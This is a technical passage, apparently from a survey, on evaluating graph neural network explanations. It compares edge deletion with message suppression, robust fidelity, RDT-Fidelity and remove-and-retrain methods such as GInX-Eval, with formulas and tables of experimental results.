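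where e<sub>ij</sub> is the raw attention score that node i gives neighbour j and the sum runs over all of i's neighbours and i itself. The weights always add up to 1. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the researcher deletes the first edge, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. Under suppression they stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and half of the total weight falls on a message of zero.

Mean aggregation fails the first condition because a zero message still counts in the denominator. Max aggregation also fails it because a zero message becomes the maximum whenever all the remaining messages are negative.

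To check that these failures matter, Di Mauro and colleagues ran untrained networks on a small irregular graph and tried every possible set of removed edges. The table shows the largest difference in the model's logit between the two operations. A logit is the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. GraphSAGE is another common architecture, and its two versions here had the same random weights.

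| Layer | Zero messages change nothing? | Weights independent of other edges? | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |

For layers that sum weighted messages, there is also a formula for the difference in what node v pools in the first layer. With U for the set of removed edges and x for the node features, it is

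$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v)$$

The sum covers only the surviving edges. In the averaging example, one message of 9 survives and its weight rises from 1/3 to 1, so the difference is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, which is the gap between 9 and 3. The removed messages add nothing to the sum because they are absent in one run and zero in the other.

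A large change in the weights can produce only a small change in output, because surviving messages of opposite sign can cancel out. The weights change most at nodes with few neighbours. Under plain averaging, losing one neighbour of three raises the remaining weights by 50%, while losing one of a hundred raises them by 1%. Atoms have few neighbours, so these changes tend to be large in molecules. A node's own state also gains weight as its neighbours disappear. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) derives the average weight on that state when edges are dropped at random. For a node with three neighbours, each with an even chance of being dropped, the average is about 0.47, compared with 0.25 when all three remain.

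*Aggregation Buffer* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by bounding how far apart a GCN layer's outputs can be for two versions of a graph. The bound contains a term for the difference between the two versions' weights. This term remains even if the node states entering the layer are identical. An ordinary neural network layer has no such term, so identical inputs give identical outputs.

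### What published methods do

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses structural deletion to search for the fewest edges whose removal changes a node's predicted class. It removes each undirected edge in both directions, recomputes the degrees, and keeps the self-loops.

The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric uses message suppression. Its documentation describes removing the explanation "from the entire graph", but the code gives the model the original edge list and a mask. The library multiplies each finished message by its mask value after the GCN layer has computed its weights from the full edge list. If an explainer gives an edge a score of 0.7 and the user sets no threshold, the removal is only partial, and the edge still sends 30% of its message. For node masks, Debian's copy of the library's *explainer.py* uses the third operation, multiplying the node's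 features by the mask.

Even "setting the edge's weight to zero" is ambiguous. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer computes each node's degree by adding up the edge weights, which the user can supply. Setting one of these weights to zero therefore has the same effect as structural deletion, whereas setting the edge's mask to zero suppresses only the message. The layer can also cache the first edge list it receives. With the cache on, a researcher who deletes an edge and runs the model again gets the old output, and so a necessity score of zero.

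Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) present the explainer SubgraphX in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. It searches for a connected subgraph that changes the output strongly when it joins random selections of the surrounding nodes. They zero the features of nodes outside the selection because deleting those nodes disturbs the structure too much. *GraphSVX* (2021) instead isolates a node by cutting its edges. A node three steps from the one whose label needs explaining then loses its route there when the nodes in between are absent, so the method adds a shortest path back in.

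Cutting all of a node's edges leaves the node in the graph, and in graph classification the model still uses that node's state in its prediction. *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) shows a case where accuracy stays high with no edges left, because the node features alone are informative. The paper proposes deleting isolated nodes as well.

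A further option is to replace the message instead of blocking it. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, observed that many edges may be useless except for their effect on these weights, which makes them hard to drop without disturbing the prediction. Their method, GraphMask, therefore substitutes a learned baseline message b for the real message m:

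$$\tilde m = z\,m+(1-z)\,b,\qquad z\in\{0,1\}$$

GraphMask chooses separately in each layer whether to keep an edge. Structural deletion cannot do this, because an edge removed from the graph is missing from every layer. In a three-layer question-answering model, GraphMask kept some edges of the most common type in the first layer and none in the other two.

Some indirect evidence suggests that deletion makes a model's behaviour more irregular. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a simpler function to a GNN's outputs for many subsets of a molecule's atoms, then uses that function to calculate the importance of atoms and pairs of atoms. On 15 small Mutagenicity molecules, the importance values for pairs had a similarity of 0.991 to the exact values (1 is perfect) when atoms outside the subset stayed in the graph with average features. When those atoms were deleted, the similarity fell to 0.886, even with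 a larger fitted function. The paper attributes the drop to the changed routes for messages.

### How much the choice matters in trained networks

An explainer that alters edges to build an explanation needs an operation for doing so, and the researcher who tests the explanation also has to choose one. Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of the edges with each operation and tested both rankings under both operations.

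Both rankings were built with Integrated Gradients, an established explanation method. Every edge gets a gate that can take any value from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The method opens all the gates together in small steps and records how strongly the output responds to each gate at each step. An edge's score is its accumulated response, and the scores add up to the difference in output between all gates open and all gates closed. The gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention in the structural ranking, and on the finished message in the suppression ranking.

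To test a ranking, they removed its top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell each time. The ranking's score is the area under the curve of that drop against the percentage of edges removed.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, four artificial and five real, and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2. Each combination of dataset and architecture had 40 networks, with ten random seeds for each depth from two to five layers, and up to 50 test graphs were explained per network. GIN served as a control because the theory predicts no difference between the two operations for that architecture. On all nine datasets, the GIN logits under the two operations agreed to within 0.00001, which is rounding error.

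Without the toxicity dataset Tox21, on which the networks had learned almost nothing, eleven combinations of GCN or GATv2 with a dataset remained. A positive number in the table means that a ranking did better than the one it was compared with when the test used the operation on which that ranking was based.

| Dataset | Architecture | Structural ranking's lead under structural deletion | Suppression ranking's lead under suppression |
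|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

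In nine of the eleven combinations both numbers are positive, so which ranking wins depends on how the tester removes edges. The leads are sizeable. The 0.892 for Mutagenicity means that the structural ranking's top edges lowered the logit by about 1.8 more than the other ranking's, averaged over the curve.

Adding the two numbers gives a broader measure, the change in the structural ranking's relative performance when the test switches from suppression to structural deletion. It is clearly positive in ten combinations, and in each of them it is positive for all ten seeds. The tenth combination is Synth-Dist, an artificial task where the network must decide whether two house shapes are near each other or far apart. There the suppression ranking did better on both tests, by 1.243 under suppression but only 0.112 under structural deletion.

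BA-2Motifs was the exception. Its sum was −0.263, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The sum was +0.43 for two-layer networks and −0.92 for four-layer ones. Di Mauro and colleagues do not explain why.

### The output measure and one-way removal

The necessity score usually measures the change in a probability, whereas these results describe the change in a logit, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose deletion lowers the predicted class's logit from 4 to 2 and the other class's from 1 to −3. The predicted class's lead grows from 3 to 5, so its probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

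When Di Mauro and colleagues used probabilities instead of logits, the totals stayed at ten and nine combinations, but both counts now included BA-2Motifs and no longer included SPMotif. When they used the predicted class's margin over the other classes, the totals were nine and eight.

An explainer may score the two stored directions of an undirected edge separately, so a deletion test can remove the message from u to v and leave the one from v to u. In a molecule, this leaves a bond that passes messages in only one direction, which a network trained on undirected graphs has never processed.

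The main results above come from removing edges in one direction only. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the scores of the two directions and removed both together, each ranking did better under its own operation in all eleven combinations. On BA-2Motifs, the sum of the two leads rose from −0.263 to +0.332. One-way removal probably explains some of that dataset's odd behaviour, but removing both directions also changes the ranking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

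### Weaker results for GNNExplainer

The pattern is much less regular for GNNExplainer, which tunes a weight for every edge. PyTorch Geometric's version applies those weights to finished messages. Di Mauro and colleagues compared it with a version that applies them before the network computes degrees or attention. Each version beat the other under its own operation in only four of the eleven combinations, and on BA-MultiShapes each lost under its own operation.

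This may be partly because GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction, while this test measures the damage from removing them. Repeated runs on the same graph also often gave weakly related rankings. In a separate trial, the rankings had not settled after 1,600 optimization steps, and the experiment used only 100. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory.

A simpler comparison avoids some of this trouble. They scored each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's version, unchanged, under both suppression and structural deletion. The two scores clearly differed in seven of the eleven combinations on the logit and in nine on the probability. Neither operation gave consistently higher scores. On BA-2Motifs, suppression scored higher on the logit and structural deletion scored higher on the probability.

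Published comparisons of explainers may therefore also depend on the operation. Yuan and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer on 50 molecules. Their test zeroed node features, as SubgraphX does when it builds its explanations. Di Mauro and colleagues used structural deletion, removing equal numbers of edges, and found that GNNExplainer's selections changed the predicted class more often than SubgraphX's in seven of nine combinations, with no clear difference in the other two. The studies used different datasets and matched the size of explanations differently, so this does not prove that the operation reversed the order, but it is a good reason not to rely on either ranking alone.

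### Choosing an operation

Di Mauro and colleagues do not recommend one operation over the other, because the two test different things. Structural deletion shows what the model would output if the connection did not exist, while suppression shows what it would output if the connection existed but carried nothing. Suppose a node averages messages of 0, 4 and 9. Suppressing the first message changes nothing, since it was already zero. Deleting that edge raises the average from 4.3 to 6.5, because the node now divides the same total by two instead of three.

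Suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training, even though it leaves the graph intact. In the attention example, the weights on real messages add up to 0.5 after suppression, whereas in training they always add up to 1.

Suppressing a message can even give a nonzero score to edges that the model cannot use. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) tested networks with mean aggregation on Reddit threads in which every node had the same feature. Averaging identical numbers gives the same result for any number of neighbours, so these networks could not detect the structure of the threads and did no better than random guessing. In such a network, deleting an edge changes nothing if both of its nodes keep another neighbour, so the necessity score is correctly zero. Suppressing one of three messages lowers the average by a third, which can change the output and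 make the edge appear important.

The experiments cover only graph classification, and the GATv2 results come only from molecules, so the counts are not an estimate of how often the problem arises elsewhere. Di Mauro and colleagues chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run but before reading these results. They ask researchers to report the operation used, the output measured, the class, and whether they removed edges in one direction or both. If the research question does not determine which operation to use, they advise testing with both. Amara and colleagues face a related choice between hard and soft removal when they retrain models on altered graphs.

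Deletion and suppression give the same result in a GIN, so there is no need to choose between them, but that result may still be unreliable. In the first example, a GIN would pool 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 from the intact graph and 9 after either operation. If nodes in its training graphs rarely had sums as low as 9, the output after either operation would be unreliable.

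## Deleting a few edges at random instead of all at once

Altering a graph less can make the model's output on it more reliable. Zheng and colleagues delete a small random part of the explanation, run the model, and repeat with other random parts until the average is stable. They call the resulting scores robust fidelity.

### What an accurate model is accurate about

A model counts as accurate if its output probabilities are close to the true ones on average over the graphs that occur. A graph that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to that average, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still count as accurate.

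Zheng and colleagues argue that a deletion test produces two graphs unlike the intact ones: the explanation alone and the graph without it. For example, keeping only a molecule's NO<sub>2</sub> group leaves an isolated fragment, while deleting the group's two bonds leaves two stray oxygen atoms beside the rest of the molecule. They checked this on the BA-2Motifs dataset by training a network to compress each graph to two numbers and plotting the results. The motifs alone and the graphs without their motifs were both clearly separated from the intact graphs.

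Their own definition of a good explanation avoids such fragments. It requires the explanation to be small, and it requires the rest of the graph to add little information about the model's prediction:

$$I\big(\hat Y;\,G\;\big|\;S\subseteq G\big)\le\zeta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|S|\le s$$

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, |S| is the number of edges in the explanation, and ζ and s are small limits. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is averaged over the explanations that the explainer returns. If the model labels every molecule that contains NO<sub>2</sub> "mutagenic", the rest of the molecule adds no information about the label, and I is zero. The definition compares whole graphs that share the explanation, so it doesn't require the model's output for a fragment.

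Nobody can compute this quantity for realistic data, because there are too many possible graphs. Deletion scores substitute for it, and Zheng and colleagues ask when these scores rank explanations in the same order as the definition does.

The ordinary scores provably rank explainers correctly in one special case. Every graph on n nodes can occur, each edge is present or absent independently of the others, and the label indicates whether the graph contains one fixed subgraph. The model always predicts the label correctly. The explainer returns the fixed subgraph with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. An explainer with a higher p then gets a better score on the difference Fid+ − Fid−. Deletion does no harm here because it always leaves another graph that could occur, and the model is right about that graph too.

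A small change breaks the result. Suppose each graph has 100 nodes and about 500 random edges, and 60% of the graphs also contain a particular ring through all the nodes. The label is "yes" if the graph contains the ring and has at least 250 edges, which practically every graph does. The perfect explanation is the ring. Deleting it changes the output to "no", as it should, but the ring alone has only 100 edges, so its output is also "no". Fid+ and Fid- are both 0.6, and their difference is zero. An explainer that selects a random 60% of the edges almost certainly splits the ring, so the output is "no" for both parts and the difference is again zero. (Zheng and colleagues, who give the general form of this example, calculate a positive score for random selection, which would be worse still.) The test therefore gives a perfect explanation and a random one the same score, even though the model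 makes no mistakes.

### Ten edges and fifty samples

The robust necessity score deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α<sub>1</sub>. The robust sufficiency score keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability α<sub>2</sub>. For M random samples per graph,

$$Fid^{+}_{\alpha_1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(G_i)_{y_i}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(G_i\setminus D_{i,m})_{y_i}\Big]$$

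$$Fid^{-}_{\alpha_2}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(G_i)_{y_i}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(S_i\cup K_{i,m})_{y_i}\Big]$$

where D is the random part of the explanation that the test deletes and K is the random part of the remaining graph that it keeps. Zheng and colleagues use α<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, α<sub>2</sub> = 0.9 and M = 50.

Take a graph with 30 edges, 10 of them in the explanation. For the necessity score, the 50 samples divide roughly like this:

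| Explanation edges deleted | Probability | Samples out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 0.07 | 4 |

The ordinary test would delete all 10 explanation edges at once. For the sufficiency score, it instead keeps only those 10, while the robust test keeps about 28 of the graph's 30 edges.

About a third of the necessity samples are identical to the original graph and contribute a change of zero, so robust scores are smaller than ordinary ones and not on the same scale. For example, if the model's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 whenever any explanation edge is missing, the ordinary score is 0.40 and the robust score is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26.

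The robust scores equal the ordinary ones when α<sub>1</sub> = 1 and α<sub>2</sub> = 0, so they still rely on unfamiliar graphs. When α<sub>1</sub> = 0 and α<sub>2</sub> = 1, the test never changes the graph, and every explanation scores zero. A useful setting lies between these extremes. Zheng and colleagues expect that deleting many edges is safe if the true label probabilities change smoothly as edges are removed, and that otherwise the test should delete only a few.

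The choice of α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> affects the scores a lot. In tests of values from 0.1 to 0.9 with a GCN, the scores ranked explanations best at α<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and α<sub>2</sub> = 0.9. On one dataset, the necessity score ranked worse explanations higher once α<sub>1</sub> rose above 0.2. Detecting this problem required the correct explanations, which researchers usually don't have for real data.

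The number of samples matters less, since average scores were stable from 10 samples to 100. With 50 samples, scoring took 4 to 17 times as long as the ordinary test.

### Ranking explanations of known quality

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues took correct explanations and made them worse by known amounts. They used BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity (which they call MUTAG) and two node-classification datasets from Ying and colleagues, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with rings attached, and Tree-Grid is a binary tree with three-by-three grids attached. For the molecules in Mutagenicity, they counted NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups as the correct explanations.

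They dropped 0 to 90% of the edges in the correct explanation and added 0 to 90% of the edges outside it, with six levels of each. They generated ten random explanations for each of the 36 combinations and measured their true quality by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an explanation into the correct one.

They then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by edit distance, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A good explanation has a small edit distance and a high necessity score, so the ideal correlation for Fid+ is −1. For Fid-, where a lower score is better, the ideal is 1.

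| Model | Dataset | Ordinary Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Ordinary Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
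| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

With the GCN, the ordinary necessity score is nearly useless on three of the four datasets, while the robust score is almost perfect on all four. But the ordinary score works fairly well on BA-2Motifs with both models, and it already gives a perfect ranking on MUTAG with GIN.

On Tree-Grid with GIN, both versions have the wrong sign, so they consistently rate worse explanations as better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this dataset because it was designed to classify whole graphs. But its test accuracy there was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. The GIN may instead recognize grid nodes from something other than the complete grid. Edit distance would then measure the wrong thing, because it compares explanations with the planted motif and not with what the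 model used.

A theorem by Zheng and colleagues partly justifies using the motif as the standard. Under a condition on the explainer, it guarantees that a good explanation of an accurate model is also nearly a good explanation of the true labels. With two classes, a model error of 1% loosens this guarantee by at most 0.08 bits, but the GCN's 19% error on the molecules loosens it by up to 0.70 bits. Because a two-class label carries at most 1 bit, the theorem guarantees very little for the molecular results.

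### Where the improvement comes from

The robust score has a second advantage, unrelated to unfamiliar graphs, in that it effectively counts the correct edges in an explanation. Suppose a motif has ten edges and the model's output falls by the same amount whenever at least one is missing. An explanation with nine of the ten edges and an explanation with only one get the same ordinary necessity score, because deleting either breaks the motif. Under the robust test, the motif breaks in 61% of samples for the nine-edge explanation and 10% for the one-edge explanation.

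The experiment varied that number, so some of the near-perfect correlation probably comes from counting. But counting can't explain all of it, because deleting edges with probability 0.3 would still break the motif more often for the fuller explanation, yet on Tree-Cycles the ranking got much worse at higher deletion rates. Larger deletions seem to worsen the ranking in themselves, as Zheng and colleagues argue.

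The published figures show that the scores detect missing edges, but not that they detect superfluous ones, because each figure averages correlations computed separately for each of the six shares of added irrelevant edges. Each correlation therefore compares only explanations with the same share of such edges.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that the robust necessity score does not detect irrelevant edges in an explanation. If two explanations contain the same ten relevant edges and one also contains ten irrelevant edges, the test deletes at least one relevant edge in 65% of samples for both. Deleting irrelevant edges changes nothing, so the two explanations get the same score. The ordinary necessity score has the same fault.

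Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, which they set from the average size of graphs in the dataset. If the test always deletes one edge, it hits a relevant edge every time in the ten-edge explanation and half the time in the twenty-edge one. They tried both versions on explanations from GSAT, a GNN that selects a subgraph and predicts from it, using an artificial dataset called Motif2. Scores run from 0 to 100:

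| Necessity score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed number of deletions | 54 | 34 |

Robust fidelity slightly favours an explanation that covers nearly the whole graph. The fixed number penalizes it.

### Randomizing features and keeping the edges

An older score also averages over random changes, but it changes features and keeps every edge. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *Zorro*, call it RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a signal can be compressed and still be reconstructed. They treat the explanation as the compressed signal and measure how often the model's prediction stays the same when all other features are replaced with random noise.

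They designed it for node classification, with an explanation that consists of selected nodes and selected features. Those entries of the feature matrix X keep their true values, and the test fills each of the others with a random value of the same feature from elsewhere in the dataset. With M for a table that has a 1 at every selected entry and a 0 elsewhere, and Z for the random values, the score is

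$$\mathrm{RDT}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\hat y(X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M))=\hat y(X)\big)\Big]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. A score of 1 means that the prediction never changed. Funke and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples.

They object to the usual alternative, setting unselected features to zero, because zeros can happen to preserve the prediction. Suppose a model outputs class 1 whenever the features of four nodes add up to at least zero. An explanation of a class 1 prediction that selects nothing passes the zero test, because the zeros add up to zero. It fails if one unselected feature is set to −1 and the rest to zero, because the sum is then negative.

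The gap between the two tests is large on real data. Funke and colleagues explained predictions for 300 nodes in each of three citation networks. On one of them, Cora, GNNExplainer's selections preserved a GCN's prediction 89% of the time when the other features were set to zero and 71% when they were randomized. With a GIN, the figures were 83% and 52%. Their own explainer, Zorro, reached about 97% in the random test, but it searches for explanations that score well on that test.

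Like the robust sufficiency score, RDT-Fidelity keeps the explanation and randomizes what is outside it. But it randomizes everything outside, while the robust sufficiency score randomizes only a tenth, and it cannot test the importance of an edge. In BA-2Motifs every node has the same features, so the random replacements are always identical to the originals, and every explanation would get a perfect score of 1, even an empty one. The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) reuses RDT-Fidelity but has separate measures for explanations that contain only nodes or edges.

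Random feature values can also form impossible combinations. If separate columns record whether an atom is carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, filling each column independently can produce an atom that is two elements at once.

### A nearly intact graph can still be impossible

Robust fidelity relies on the idea that a graph missing a few edges is close to the data. Zheng and colleagues build this into the theorem that supports their scores. They assume that the model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

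$$\Big(\frac{1}{d+1}\Big)^{\delta}$$

where d is the number of edges by which the graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and δ sets how fast reliability falls. If δ is 0.1, agreement is 93% for one missing edge and 79% for ten. This treats every single-edge deletion as equally harmless, although deleting one bond can leave a structure that could not exist as a molecule. The theorem also applies only in the limit of very large graphs, and its proof shows that a lower bound on the score rises as explanations improve, which is weaker than showing that the score itself does.

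They checked the assumption on BA-2Motifs by plotting the altered graphs with the same compression network, and these overlapped with the originals. The overlap is unsurprising for the necessity score, because a motif in this dataset has only five or six edges, so more than half of the samples are just the original graph with nothing deleted.

The overlap is harder to interpret for the sufficiency score. A connected graph of 25 nodes needs at least 24 edges, and these graphs have about 26, with the few extra edges forming the loops of the motif. Nearly every edge outside the motif is therefore the only link between two parts of the graph. There are about 20 such edges, and the chance of keeping them all is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, so most of the altered graphs are disconnected, while the training graphs are connected.

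The robust sufficiency score still ranked explanations perfectly on BA-2Motifs, probably because random deletion does about the same damage for every explanation of similar size. This shifts all the scores by a similar amount without changing their order. If so, the robust scores are more trustworthy for comparing explanations than as absolute measures.

One molecule from Zheng and colleagues' case studies fits this reading. They scored the correct explanation and a wrong one that lacked the evidence for the label:

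| Explanation | Ordinary Fid+ | Ordinary Fid- | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| Wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The wrong explanation does better on both ordinary scores, and the correct one does better on the robust scores. But the model's probability still fell by 0.303 when the test kept the correct explanation whole and removed about a tenth of the other bonds. Either the model depends on the rest of the molecule, or removing a few bonds is enough to disrupt its prediction.

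Deleting fewer edges doesn't settle what deletion means either, and Di Mauro and colleagues show that fidelity scores depend on this choice. Zheng and colleagues define their fidelity scores by removing edges from the graph, so a GCN recomputes the weights on the remaining messages. A low deletion rate makes this happen at fewer nodes but does not prevent it.

### Evidence that small deletions miss

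Small deletions work well when the prediction needs every edge of the evidence, but they work badly when one edge can substitute for another. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, the output changes only when both are deleted, which happens in 1% of samples. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 samples deletes both, and the explanation then gets a necessity score of zero. The ordinary test finds the effect because it deletes both edges at once.

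Backups occur in real graphs. Funke and colleagues found nodes in citation networks with several separate explanations, each sufficient alone. Researchers have also begun to design explainers for edges that act together. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) introduces one, SeeExplainer, and scores it with the ordinary Fid+ and Fid-. Full deletion has an advantage for such edges if the model's output on the remaining graph is reliable.

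Deleting edges also misses evidence in the nodes, no matter how many edges are deleted. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained GNNs to predict accurately while giving explanations unrelated to their predictions. In one artificial dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, and the models learned to give one of these two nodes as the explanation.

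In the robust sufficiency test, the researchers rejected an explanation if any of 50 random edge deletions outside it changed the predicted class. All the explanations were wrong, so a good test should reject nearly all of them. On the coloured graphs, the test rejected 0%, 8% and 11% across three architectures. Removing edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so the prediction rarely changes. The test rejected 70% to 75% of explanations on molecules and about 99% on graphs made from images of digits.

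### How researchers use the scores now

Papers still use full deletion, often with a warning. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) removes the entire explanation and uses the scores only to compare methods under the same procedure. That limit is reasonable, but the GCN results above show that even the comparison can rank methods in the wrong order. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity for completeness but relies mainly on agreement with human annotations, because a poor fidelity score may reflect a model that generalizes badly to altered graphs. Agreement with annotations avoids that problem, but it measures whether an explanation is correct about the world rather than about the model.

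Other tests, including SimOAR, by Fang and colleagues, also limit how many edges they alter. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop robust fidelity, criticize it in *F-Fidelity*. They point out that a tenth of a large explanation is still a lot to delete, and that some models are unreliable after even a slight change, so they fine-tune the model on randomly altered inputs before testing it.

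## Retraining the model on graphs with edges removed

If a model has trained on graphs with edges removed, such graphs are no longer unusual inputs, so researchers can test large deletions as well as small ones. If the model still predicts worse without certain edges, those edges probably contain information that the rest of the graph doesn't.

### Remove and retrain

The idea comes from image research. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Hooker and colleagues used an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replaced the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, trained a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They did the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.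 Lower accuracy means a better explanation method, because the method found pixels that the retrained network needed to classify the images accurately.

The image classifier ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from missing information.

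Retraining also changed the results for explanation methods. Three popular gradient-based methods seemed to find important pixels when the model wasn't retrained, but after retraining, removing their top pixels lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

### GInX-Eval step by step

Amara and colleagues adapted ROAR to graph classification in GInX-Eval. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use an explainer to score the edges of every training and test graph.
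2. Remove the highest-scoring 10% of edges from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the GNN on the reduced training graphs, which means continuing to train it from its existing weights instead of starting from scratch.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, then repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

According to the paper's text, each round starts from the original model, but in its pseudocode each starts from the previous round's model. One fine-tuning run took between 24 seconds and 5 minutes, and each explainer needs about ten runs. Amara and colleagues therefore offer GInX-Eval for checking other metrics, not for routine scoring.

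The GInX score is the share of test graphs that the fine-tuned model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat y_t(G_i\setminus S_i^t)=y_i\big)$$

Here S<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> is the top fraction t of the edges in graph i, ŷ<sub>t</sub> is the prediction of the model fine-tuned at that level, and y<sub>i</sub> is the true label. A high score means the removed edges were informative. The formula allows scores up to 1, but a model that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time, so the practical maximum in such a task is about 0.5.

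A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.55 in a single step. If this happens as the first 10% of edges are removed, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. If it happens as the share of edges removed rises from 80% to 90%, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

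### Hard and soft removal

Amara and colleagues tried two ways of removing edges. Hard removal takes the edges out of the graph, while soft removal keeps them and sets their weights to zero.

Soft removal leaks information because a weight of zero does not block the message in the networks they used. Their version of GIN adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's state before sending it, so the neighbour's state is still sent when the weight is zero. In their graph attention network, the edge weight supplies only one of the two terms in the attention score. Soft removal here is therefore weaker than the message suppression that Di Mauro and colleagues studied, which sets the whole message to zero.

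Amara and colleagues removed 90% of the edges in MUTAG (here a set of 2,951 molecules, so a version of Mutagenicity), starting with the known correct ones. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell by 10% with soft removal and 28% with hard removal. Elsewhere the paper gives the hard-removal drop as 0.18, which is still larger than the soft-removal drop. The main results use hard removal.

### Random and inverted explanations

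To check the ordinary scores, Amara and colleagues compared explainers against three artificial edge rankings. Truth puts the known correct edges first, Inverse puts them last, and Random scores edges at random. The researchers measured how well each explanation alone preserved the model's output. This is the sufficiency test with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

Random came first on BA-2Motifs. On MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten zeros and ones, Inverse came first by a wide margin. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings in molecules.

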